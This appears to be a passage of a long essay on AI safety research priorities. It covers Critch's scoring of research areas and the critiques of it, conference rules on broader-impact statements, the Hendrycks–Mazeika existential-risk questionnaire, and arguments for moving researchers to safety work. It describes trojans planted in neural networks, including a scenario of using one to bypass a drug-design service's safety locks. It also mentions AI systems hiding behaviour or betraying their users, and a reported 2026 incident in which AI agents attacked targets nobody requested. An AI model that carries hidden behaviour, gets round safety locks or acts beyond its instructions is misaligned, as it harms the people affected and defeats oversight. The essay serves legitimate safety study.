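The areas are listed from least to most socially complex. The top three, which Critch classes as involving no people, score 3 or less for helpfulness, while the bottom three, which involve several people, score 6 or more.

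Accountability gets an 8 mainly because of its possible effect on companies. Critch points out that a business working with dangerous viruses must have a licence, follow standard safety procedures, and allow outside audits. In 2020, a technology company faced no comparable public rules and could build almost any algorithm in private, including a misaligned superintelligence. He hopes that researchers who are uncomfortable with opaque AI systems will become uncomfortable with opaque AI companies too. The area scores only 3 for educational value because there was little technical work to study.

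He gives interpretability an 8 for three reasons. He expects it to help developers misjudge their own systems less often, and to let outsiders hold developers responsible for how a system reasons before it does any damage. He suspects the third reason will matter most. Without it, institutions and countries that rely heavily on AI may become impossible for others to understand, which would make it hard for them to trust each other enough to sign a treaty. He cites theoretical work in which players cooperate more readily when each can partly see how the others decide.

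Preference learning, which infers what people want so that a machine can act on it, gets a 1. Critch expects companies to use it to model customers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He also thinks it leads to earlier deployment of powerful systems. He considers two ways it could still help. People could use the alignment of one machine as a metaphor for aligning the whole world's AI, but this leaves out the interactions between many parties, which he thinks are the hardest part. Or someone could use well-aligned systems to police all other AI, which he says amounts to taking over the world in the name of safety.

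In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger express a milder version of the same doubt. They write that existing methods may be too crude to direct a prepotent system, and that the research needs to concentrate on methods that scale. Critch's score of 1 applies to the area as it was, so a project that concentrated on scalable methods could deserve a much higher score.

Robustness also gets a 1, because companies will pay for it anyway and its researchers seldom think about society. Critch found Thomas Dietterich's paper on making human organisations robust the most valuable in this area for existential safety, though he admits it isn't really about the topic. Other researchers had cited it only eight times.

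A low mark can mean that an area does little, or that it could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason, gets a 3. Critch thinks targeted work in it could be extremely helpful, but the same theory could help advertisers control public opinion, and the 3 combines both possibilities. A reader who posts as Raemon, reviewing Critch's post a year later, complained that the table doesn't distinguish the two kinds of area. That is a serious omission for someone choosing a project, because the choice matters far more in an area that could do both good and harm.

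### Showing that a public demand can be met

The high marks Critch gives depend largely on one argument about politics. He expects the public to demand over the next 10 to 30 years that AI be fair, not damage democracy, and not cause extinction. Because lawmakers rarely require what seems impossible, Critch thinks computer scientists can help most by predicting a demand and publishing the beginnings of a solution before the public makes that demand.

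Suppose a parliament wants banks to explain every loan that an algorithm refuses. If the necessary methods are ten years away, the banks can truthfully say that the law is unworkable. That excuse is much weaker if a working method has already been published, and weaker still once one bank adopts it, because its competitors can no longer claim that nobody can do it. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how good their solutions are, since the whole effect depends on their being credible.

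Critch sees fairness and interpretability research as responses to demands that people were already making in 2020, and computational social choice as a response to a demand he expects later. He predicts that companies will sell well-aligned AI widely, because hoarding it would lose them money and political goodwill. Society will then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so they will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Somebody must work out beforehand what those algorithms should enforce and how to combine the wishes of millions of people. Critch doesn't want to leave this to future AI systems, because people who had never worked on the problem could not check the answers. He concedes that he may be wrong about AI spreading widely.

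Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, accepted the principle but ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. His reason, given in a comment on Critch's post, was that governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI that they already apply to medical equipment, without any new technology. Those rules require companies to document every step of development, and regulators can keep a product off the market if the records are not good enough.

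Holtman's objection is strongest against the mark for accountability. Critch compares accountability to licences and audits for handling viruses, and a government can introduce those for AI without new research on machine learning. The objection is weaker against the mark for interpretability, because a rule that a company's AI must not deceive people can't be enforced if nobody can tell when it does.

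Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, used Critch's argument to dispute his lowest marks. Shah argued that most public demands will take the form "make your AI have property P", where P is a vague word like "fair". To comply, developers must first teach the system which behaviour counts as P, which is close to preference learning, and then make sure it behaves that way in new situations, which is robustness. He concluded that if Critch is right about public demands, these two areas are among the best ways to meet them.

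Critch did not reply to Shah's comment. He could have answered that companies will do this research anyway, so an extra researcher adds little. That would justify a low mark for an additional contribution, but it is a different claim from saying the areas are of little use.

Daniel Filan objected that Critch wrote as if public demands were good by default. Established companies often shape regulation to burden newcomers, and voters sometimes demand rules on subjects they know little about. Filan was also frustrated by Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, as a first step in humanity's bargaining with technology companies. He thought Critch was confusing the people of Europe with the EU's institutions.

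Critch replied that he valued the law for starting a process that gives governments a say in what AI systems may learn about people. He defended fairness research on similar grounds, saying that people fight less when things are fairer, and that thinking about fairness at all matters more than finding the best definition. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should work on legitimate demands. His argument therefore also requires researchers to judge whether a demand deserves to succeed.

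### How the forecasts are turning out

Critch's forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can check them yet. He predicted that neglect would fall most for interpretability (from 6 to 2) and multi-agent learning (from 4 to 0), and that it would fall from 1 to 0 for preference learning.

Critch thought interpretability would attract companies because not understanding their own systems would slow product development. Interest has grown, and Silva and Oduro counted about 19 papers on interpretability and monitoring in 2020 and about 420 in 2025. But Critch's mark measures progress against need, which grows as AI systems become more capable, so papers can multiply twentyfold while the shortfall stays the same. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand the systems, which suggests the field is not close to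 2 out of 10.

Silva and Oduro's count also combines explaining opaque systems with building interpretable ones, which Critch treats as separate aims. Following Cynthia Rudin, he calls a system interpretable only if its reasoning is structured so that people can follow it without extra engineering. Silva and Oduro would count a paper as interpretability research if it worked out what part of an opaque language model does, but such a paper would not help build systems that meet Rudin's definition.

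On preference learning, Critch was right about commercial demand. He cited as an example a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others on training a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, and companies later made such training a standard part of building chatbots. But a neglect of 0 would mean that no shortfall remains, which is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. A defender of the forecast could say that the agents may have known what people wanted and failed to act on it. Critch and Krueger do distinguish learning a preference from acting in line with it, but people need systems that act in line with their preferences.

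The incident also fits Critch's reason for giving multi-agent learning a 2 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines, and feared that better cooperation among machines could harm people. It isn't clear how much this research area contributed to OpenAI's agents, so the incident supports his general worry more than it supports the score. He also doubted that the field would become more concerned with society, and he and Nick Hay found little sign of such a change in 2022.

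He predicted the least change for agent foundations, and that forecast looks the most accurate so far. He expected the area to stay neglected, with its neglect score falling only from 8 to 7, because MIRI produced about half of the world's progress on it and universities showed little interest. In Silva and Oduro's count, the number of conference papers on agent foundations hardly changed between 2020 and 2025.

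Critch seems to have predicted quite well where researchers and money would go. His predictions about progress are much harder to judge because he never specified how much progress would be enough.

### A million safe operations

Critch uses a short calculation to explain why agent foundations matters. He imagines an operation involving AI that happens a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system in a new setting, or one AI system building another. Each occurrence could, in principle, lead to extinction. He asks how safe each one must be for people to be just 55% confident that all of them are safe.

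If each operation is safe with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* multiplied by itself a million times:

*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

Each operation must therefore be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, which allows roughly six failures in ten million operations. A one-in-a-million chance of failure per operation would lower the overall probability of safety to 37%, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance would make disaster practically certain.

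Critch makes the same point about harm that accumulates, such as pollution. He writes that to keep the total harm from a million operations below 100 units, each may cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct limit is 0.0001, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The probability calculation is right but easy to misread. The 99.99994% is an average of probabilities that each assume all the earlier operations went well. If a million copies of one program do the same job in the same conditions, they will probably all be safe or all share the same flaw. Someone who is 55% sure that the design is safe is then 55% sure that all million copies are safe. The calculation is most worrying when each operation brings a new danger, for instance because the world keeps changing.

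Testing can't easily provide this level of confidence. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe a million times after seeing it go well a thousand times in a controlled setting. By a standard statistical rule, a thousand successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, even if conditions stay the same. That limit is 5,000 times the rate his calculation allows. So people would need to understand why the operation is safe, and he hopes agent foundations can help.

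### Objections to the marks

Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that making sure a system keeps behaving well after it has passed its tests is a robustness problem. Critch had said so himself in a note on why robustness is worth studying. If humanity's survival may depend on solving this problem, it is hard to understand why Critch gave robustness research a 1 for helpfulness.

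Christiano and Critch disagree about how companies decide when to release a product. In Christiano's picture, a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to, say, 10. If the system has 6 for reliability and 3 for speed, research that raises reliability to 7 lets the company release it at once, and customers get a more reliable product than if the company had waited for a faster one. In Critch's picture, the company releases the system once reliability reaches a fixed level, say 8. Research on robustness then only makes the release happen sooner, without making the released product any safer.

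Critch confirmed that he more or less assumed this, because he thinks reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can roughly ignore everything else. Neither of them offered evidence of how companies decide. The answer probably differs between products, since a company can release a chatbot that is often wrong but not a car that crashes. A single mark for the whole area has to average over such cases.

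Christiano's other main objection was that alignment reduces risk directly. AI systems might competently pursue things that nobody wants, and this becomes less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do. People could also use such systems to make the world safer without taking it over, for example by having them help negotiate and draft agreements. A commenter named Nisan added that better alignment methods could also strengthen public demand that companies not release products that do what no one wants.

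Christiano also questioned why computational social choice should matter so much more than other areas. He expected firms and governments to use well-aligned AI themselves, and thought improving those institutions was among the most important things anyone could do. But he doubted that this work would look much like AI research, or that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

In reply, Critch focused on what happens after alignment succeeds. He compared giving everyone a powerful, obedient assistant to "turning up the volume" on each person's ability to act, which doesn't make society as a whole any more likely to survive. He wanted AI systems whose actions other people can see and recognize as fair, so that the systems fit into society from the start. Otherwise, he expected disputes over what the systems were doing, and the resulting instability would raise existential risk.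 He thought problems like these were more likely to cause existential failure than individual systems disobeying their owners.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy distinguished three kinds of progress: in AI capability, in aligning one system with one user, and in aligning all systems with society. If aligning single systems falls behind capability, nobody gets what they want. If single-system alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, a small group may gain absolute power and abuse it. Where an extra researcher does the most good then depends on questions the two sides would have to settle: how fast each kind of alignment will advance anyway, how hard it is, whether one has to come first, and how bad rule by a small group would be compared with the loss of everything. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments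 on these points. Critch responded with another post of stories about how societies full of AI could fail.

Rohin Shah also thought the main disagreement was about the size of the risks. He had put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% if nobody worked to prevent it out of concern for the long-term future. That figure is low partly because companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what people want. He and Critch may therefore agree about companies' incentives, but Shah was far more optimistic that governments and other institutions would cope.

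Marks for whole areas also depend on where the borders between areas are. Sammy Martin, another commenter, was studying how voting rules affect the behaviour of learning agents. The same project belongs to both multi-agent learning, which gets a 2, and computational social choice, which gets a 7.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (June 2024), Critch claims that nobody can adequately check whether a purely technical research area, including alignment, will help or hinder human flourishing unless they have a model of how people will use the results. His own table relies on such a model, which assumes that companies release products as soon as they are reliable enough, lawmakers act once a solution exists, and institutions can't keep up without help. Christiano expects institutions to do better, so he would fill in the table differently. A student who uses Critch's table to choose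 a thesis topic is adopting his view of companies and governments as well as his scores.

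## Asking authors to write down the harm their work could do

Critch scored whole research areas, so his table can't show whether the people behind a particular paper thought about its effects. The simplest way to find out is to have them write down what they considered. In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers, who advise conferences and journals on which papers to accept, require authors to discuss the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Reviewers have leverage that an ethics course lacks, because computer scientists' careers depend on getting papers accepted.

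### From proposal to conference rule

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to submit a statement on the possible consequences of their work for society, "both positive and negative". The statement did not count towards the page limit. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), the organisers wanted authors to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

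The penalties were mild. Reviewers checked whether authors had dealt with the subject adequately, but the conference did not reject papers solely because of the statement. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data.

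Authors had little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wished they had seen examples. The official instructions did include a note for theorists who could foresee no effect on society from their work.

NeurIPS has since dropped the separate section. Authors should still consider possible harm, but they may discuss it anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS (2026) requires main-track authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and effects on society, including whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. In the main-track handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some items is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

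Some authors answer "no" in the checklist. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, explains that its introduction briefly mentions a benefit and that it does not address any negative effects. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of optimisation, answers "N/A" on the grounds that it is foundational theory with no direct route to deployment. It adds that a discussion of broader impact can follow "if required by venue policy".

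The NeurIPS Code of Ethics lists harms that authors should consider, including discrimination, surveillance, fraud and damage to the environment. Under "safety", researchers should consider foreseeable situations in which people could use their technology to injure or kill. Human extinction would qualify, but the code doesn't mention it, or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Most researchers can also leave extinction out because the code covers only "foreseeable" situations, and hardly anyone can foresee a route from one theorem to a catastrophe.

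If a reviewer suspects a violation of the code, an ethics committee comments on the paper. The committee can't reject it, though the conference's programme chairs can in extreme cases.

The other two large machine-learning conferences are ICML and ICLR. ICML (2026) includes a policy on impact statements in its call for papers, and in 2025 ICML told authors who use copyrighted data to address this in their impact statements. At ICLR, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

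Computer security conferences are stricter. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 rules of six and found that all of them can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules. One, USENIX, requires a separate ethics section in which authors identify who could be affected, weigh harm against benefit and describe what they did to reduce the harm. But none of the six requires every author to discuss misuse, though many papers in the field describe new ways to attack computers.

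### What authors wrote

The 2020 rule produced 1,898 published statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects them all in a dataset and adds where their authors worked and for what kind of institution, to allow comparisons by subject, region and employer.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 impact statements and grouped the contents into themes. They looked at whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific the descriptions were and how certain the authors sounded. They also recorded which areas of life the authors expected their work to affect, such as privacy, labour and the environment, and what the authors recommended for reducing harm.

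Specificity matters because authors can write a vague statement without thinking about their own work. "This technology could be misused", for example, is true of almost any method. Authors have to imagine a user and a purpose to write that a landlord could use a model to guess tenants' religion from their photographs. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found efficiency and robustness among the areas of impact, which suggests that some authors met the requirement partly by listing the ordinary technical merits of their work.

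Neither study set out to count how many statements mentioned extinction or catastrophe. Ashurst and colleagues give examples of themes from both studies, and human survival isn't among them, though some authors may well have mentioned it. Anyone could now search the dataset for it, but the results would need careful reading, since a search for "extinction" would find authors who dismiss the idea and miss those who wrote only of "long-term safety".

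A low count wouldn't prove that authors hadn't thought about existential risk, either. In 2021 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors published a research agenda for academics, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He later explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the risk.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that many AI music researchers leave out the ethics statement, and that those who write one often avoid the ethical implications of their work. The review also criticises the NeurIPS checklist for teaching researchers that ethics is bureaucracy.

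### Whether writing about harm changes the research

A statement could be sincere and specific and still have no effect on what its authors do next. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether criticism from reviewers changes what authors do. The study used ICLR because it is the only one of the three conferences that publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews.

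They found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, of which 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. They searched a research database for newer versions of these papers, read each likely match, and confirmed 446 matches. For each pair, they checked whether the authors had changed the part of the work that the reviewer was concerned about.

In 217 cases (49%) nothing relevant had changed. In another 153 (34%) the authors had mainly changed how they described the work, for example by adding a paragraph on its limitations. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing names from a dataset or adding a safety evaluation.

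The 17% may be too low as a measure of influence, because the study would miss anyone who abandoned a project after a flag. It may also be too high, since some of the 76 could have made the change for unrelated reasons. A flag can also be mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so there was a good chance that the next conference's reviewers would not raise it. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One called peer review "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

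These flags covered issues such as privacy, fairness and harmful applications, where a reviewer can often point to a particular dataset or use. If such specific criticism rarely changes a project, a general remark about human survival would probably do so even less often.

### A questionnaire about existential risk

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the "x-risk sheet", a 15-question form about existential risk that researchers can fill in and attach to a safety paper as an appendix. Critch and Krueger had already listed possible side effects for whole research directions, and the sheet applies a similar approach to a single paper.

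Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow their approach from engineers who work on chemical plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems. They break down the risk from any source of danger like this:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical company can use less poisonous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build its plant far from a town (less exposure), or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika connect alignment with hazard, monitoring with exposure, and robustness with vulnerability. In a longer version of the formula, they divide the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. If people lost control of a very powerful system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit.

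They also take from safety engineering the idea that accidents in complicated systems rarely have a single root cause. A study that doesn't prevent any particular disaster may still help by making safety features cheaper or warning systems more reliable. The sheet therefore has one question for direct effects and another for indirect ones.

Hendrycks and Mazeika include five completed examples. One is for *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network. A network with a trojan might classify every road sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. The paper's method searches for the trigger, such as the sticker, and then trains the network to ignore it. The table gives shortened versions of the questions, the reasons for them and Hendrycks and Mazeika's answers.

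| Question | Reason for it | Answer for *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | Authors have to make a case | Trojans are a small-scale model of behaviour that future AI systems might hide |
| 2. Which dangers does it reduce directly? | Connects the work to particular failures | Hidden functions, sudden betrayal by an AI system, control by attackers |
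| 3. Which contributing factors does it improve? | Disasters have many indirect causes | Inspection, monitoring, transparency, safety culture |
| 4. In what scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | Some useful work could not prevent a catastrophe | Attackers use a trojan to bypass the safety locks on a drug-design service and design a biological weapon |
| 5. Are the results fragile or untested on leading models? | Fragile results seldom influence later systems | No |
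| 6. Is it implausible that a machine could do this much better than people? | If so, human-level AI may make the work obsolete | No |
| 7. Does it depend on hand-made features, experts or human reliability? | People are unreliable, and hand-made methods tend to lose out | Yes |
| 8. Does it cost capability or profit? | Companies may not use it unless the law requires it | No |
| 9. How does it help safety more than capabilities? | Authors have to compare the two | The method is too specific to trojans to help much with anything else |
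| 10. How could it speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | Authors have to argue against themselves | Armed forces might trust AI more and use it in weapons |
| 11. Does it advance ordinary capabilities tasks? | Suggests a side effect on capabilities | No |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as planning, efficiency or optimisation? | Same | No |
| 13. Does skill at the task go with general intelligence in people? | Same | No |
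| 14. Does the safety benefit come from advancing capabilities? | Same | No |
| 15. What else should readers know? | Room for doubts and explanations | The method may not work on every attack, but the benefits outweigh the danger in answer 10 |

Eight of the questions (5 to 8 and 11 to 14) are checkboxes, and each tick is a warning sign. The sheet has no total score, and it includes a notice that no single answer is enough to decide whether a paper matters to existential risk.

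The first answer assumes that work on trojans applies to the hidden behaviour that worries safety researchers. Readers can dispute this, because an attacker plants a trojan deliberately, whereas the hidden behaviour might develop by itself during training. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the work could be irrelevant if the two turn out to be very different. They think there is at least some chance that it will carry over, partly because deep learning seems likely to last.

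Someone else could have filled in the boxes differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend their "no" to question 5 by saying that the method worked on five research datasets and against many attacks, but they don't say whether any of the networks were among the most advanced of their time. They also don't explain their one tick, at question 7.

One fact can also count both for and against a paper. Their example covers adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to deliberate attacks by attacking it while it learns. The method lowers accuracy and raises costs, so they tick question 8 because companies may refuse to pay. Under question 9, they use the same loss of accuracy as part of the argument that the work favours safety over capabilities.

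The sheet covers some things that a general impact statement misses. The optimisation paper with "N/A" on its NeurIPS checklist would need a tick at question 12, because optimisation is one of the general goals listed there. The tick wouldn't mean the paper is dangerous, but its authors could no longer dismiss the question of harm just because the work has no direct product.

However, authors who have never considered existential risk would have trouble with question 1, which assumes that the work is meant to reduce it. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet for safety papers, so it suits these authors least.

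### Who has used it

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues, in a completed sheet in its appendix, that better forecasts could help institutions make better decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so slow the development of AI weapons. Each step is plausible, but the chain is long, and a paper on almost any useful source of information could make a similar argument.

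Later that year, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine-learning safety that its organisers believed was the first at a leading machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), they set aside $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. To qualify, researchers had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it, but the announcement did not require them to use the sheet.

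The form has been used little since it was published in 2022, and NeurIPS has not made it part of its rules for authors. Two of the five examples in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper are for papers they had co-written.

### Ritual, foresight and cost

The most obvious objection is that authors will learn which answers people want and give those. One critic of the sheet raised this on a web forum and cited the forecasting paper as an example of unconvincing answers. ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks but was speaking for himself, agreed that people will exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit vague claims and social influence much more.

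In his view, researchers who want safety funding will tell donors that their work helps with safety whether or not a form exists. Without a form, they can change the story for each listener, and critics have no fixed claim to attack. If authors must fill in the form, those who present capabilities research as safety have to either admit what it is or publish a contorted argument that others can refute.

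This is a good defence if someone reads the answers and objects. ThomasW hoped that funders and reviewers would, but the ICLR study showed that conference reviewers have not done so reliably with ethical concerns. Even Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples contain some routine answers. Four of the five list better "safety culture" as an indirect benefit, which would be very hard to disprove. In question 10, authors are supposed to argue against themselves, but Hendrycks and Mazeika answered "N/A" for a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power.

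In another example, however, Hendrycks, Mazeika and their co-authors answered the same question by admitting a side effect of their work. To test whether agents in text-based games behave morally, they had modified a popular software library so that it generated text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They recorded this as a contribution to capabilities, but a minor one because similar tools already existed. A paper about morality would not normally mention such a side effect.

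Another objection is that authors can't predict what their work will lead to. Critch and Krueger conceded this about whole research directions, and a single result is presumably even harder to predict. The sheet partly avoids this problem because authors only have to describe a scenario that could happen, not forecast what will. Hendrycks and Mazeika also encourage them to say what would change their minds. That answer can be useful even if the scenario never occurs, because other researchers can see which assumption to test. It is much less useful for deciding whether the work should go ahead, since authors who can imagine one good and one bad outcome still don't know which is more likely.

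Reviewers would also have to spend time on the sheets. Silva and Oduro's count implies that ten conferences accepted about 20,000 papers in 2025, of which 1,282 were about safety. If four reviewers each spent ten minutes on every sheet, the sheets for accepted papers alone would take about 13,000 hours, or about 850 hours if only safety papers had one. Many reviewers would be poor judges of the answers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gave up on rating papers for their importance to existential risk, partly because people disagreed on the ratings.

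ThomasW was wary of having every conference adopt the sheet and suggested requiring it only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding. This would limit the extra work. It would also reduce empty answers, because those authors have made a claim that they can be asked to defend. But it would exempt nearly all capabilities research, including the work that raises the risk most. To reach capabilities researchers without asking them 15 questions, a conference could add one question to its existing checklist about how the work might affect people's ability to control more advanced AI systems. Many would answer "N/A", but a reviewer could then ask why.

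Whatever the questions are, authors usually answer them too late. By the time a paper reaches reviewers, its authors have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, while the design can still change. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flags. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. If research projects are at all similar, researchers would gain more from filling in the sheet before choosing a project than after finishing the paper, and they can do that without a conference requiring it.

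## The case for moving more machine-learning effort to safety

Researchers who consider existential risk before choosing a project may decide to work on something else. Supporters of AI safety want many researchers to move to safety work, and about 70% of the researchers in recent AI Impacts surveys want more safety research. The usual reasons, which support somewhat different moves, are that an extra researcher achieves more in a small field, that companies spend too little on protection that benefits everyone, that safety methods take time to develop, and that people who build a dangerous technology have a duty to make it safe.

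### An extra researcher in a small field

A newcomer to a small field can often find important problems that nobody has tried, whereas in a crowded field somebody else would probably have made the newcomer's discovery a few months later. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They argue that more research may bring progress because many safety problems have received comparatively little work.

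This reasoning also requires that the problems in the small field matter about as much as those elsewhere, and that the field is small for some reason other than difficulty. If only ten people work on a problem, others may have overlooked it, or they may have tried it and given up.

The argument weakens as the safety field grows. It also applies within safety, where Silva and Oduro found hundreds of papers on interpretability but only two on control. A safety researcher who switches from interpretability to control may therefore add more than an image-recognition researcher who takes up interpretability, even though the first move doesn't increase the total amount of safety research.

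### Protection that nobody can sell

Suppose a company could spend $100 million on research that would lower the expected damage from AI worldwide by $1 billion. If the company would suffer only 2% of that damage, the research would save it $20 million. Funding the research would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though the world would gain ten times what the research cost. Competitors could also use the published results for free.

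Bengio and Hinton expect companies to behave this way. The *Science* paper warns of companies "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences". Hinton told the Senate of Canada in February 2026 that companies that want short-term profits won't make human safety their top priority. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some industry insiders think the race for supremacy in AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

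But companies have reasons to pay for safety work that improves their products, so the argument applies only to the work they can't sell. It also supports public funding and regulation better than it supports an individual researcher changing careers, since someone has to pay the researcher after the move.

Research and regulation can reinforce each other. Bengio and colleagues think that without research breakthroughs, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take the risk. A cheaper way of making systems safe would reduce what a company loses by being careful.

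### Having the methods ready

Critch wants researchers to publish a method before the public demands it, so that lawmakers can require it. The plan in *Science* depends on such methods. Under it, strict rules would take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain levels of capability, and developers would have to show in advance that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

Both requirements depend on tests that don't yet work well enough. A test can show that a system can help with a cyberattack, but a system that fails the test may still succeed under slightly different conditions. Until the tests improve, a regulator has to set limits well below the dangerous level, and companies will complain that the limits are arbitrary.

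Methods also have to exist before the dangerous systems do. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. Their comparison leaves out two numbers. Early research is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger arrives before later research could be ready, *r* is the share of the loss that early research would prevent, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the research. They compare *L* with *C*. They also admit that technical work may not solve the problems in time, which means that *r* could be very small.

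Because the loss would be extinction, even a small *r* can justify early research. If *p* is 1% and *r* is 0.1%, early research saves 80,000 of eight billion lives in expectation. That is a good reason to do some of it, but the *r* of a particular project may be lower than 0.1%.

### The builders' duty

The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) quotes Stuart Russell, another author of the *Science* paper, who calls it "utterly reckless" to make AI systems more capable before anyone understands how to make them safe. This is a claim about responsibility, so it doesn't depend on where an extra researcher achieves most. A chemical company has to fix its leaking tanks even if the repair money would save more lives when spent on malaria treatment.

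Bengio and colleagues apply the principle to AI by placing the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in aviation and medical devices. This duty is clearest for the few companies that build the most capable systems, and less clear for a statistician whose theorem may be used in one of them.

A duty to make a technology safe doesn't require spending a fixed share of the budget on safety research. Builders who make a system safe with a tenth of their budget have done their duty, and they shouldn't deploy a system that even half the budget can't make safe. They could also fulfil the duty by not building the system, which takes no safety research.

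### Critch's proposal for the whole profession

In his 2020 overview, Critch suggested a much larger move than most supporters of safety research want. He thought AI would be better for the world if most researchers switched to human-robot interaction, which studies how people and machines, usually physical robots, act together. He expected the switch to force researchers to think more often about real people and their "desires, values, and vulnerabilities".

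Critch also thought the work would teach them something about AI and society. A person working beside a robot can't consciously follow all its possible positions and movements. He expects humanity as a whole to be in the same situation, with AI changing the world in more ways than people can keep track of.

Critch considered it reasonable, "as in, >1% likely", that the switch might happen if 100 more researchers made it their goal. A 1% chance of moving half of the roughly 165,000 researchers on the UCL team's list is equivalent to moving about 830 people for certain, or eight for each of the 100 advocates. That calculation assumes the switch would have no chance of happening without the advocates, and Critch didn't estimate that chance. He also offered no evidence for the 1% figure and expected the change to take 20 to 30 years.

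Critch calls human-robot interaction an established and vibrant field, and the proposal doesn't rest on its being small. He tells readers who hope to have a large influence on a young field to discount his neglect scores for human-robot interaction. He recommends it to researchers who want to "do the right thing" by moving to an area that nearly everyone should move to, a reason closer to the argument from duty.

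Moving researchers to safety helps only if it changes what they think about, and it may not. A researcher who spends all day considering whether a robot will frighten a hospital patient is thinking about a real person, but not necessarily about human survival. Critch has also seen research in this area that aims to deceive people.

### What targets people have proposed

The best-known target is in the *Science* paper, which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this as comparable to their funding for capabilities. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. The *Science* paper justifies its target by what is at stake, without calculating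 the figure.

The target covers more than interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also list robustness, reducing bias, and defences against AI-enabled influence campaigns, so a company could meet the target while spending very little on preventing loss of control.

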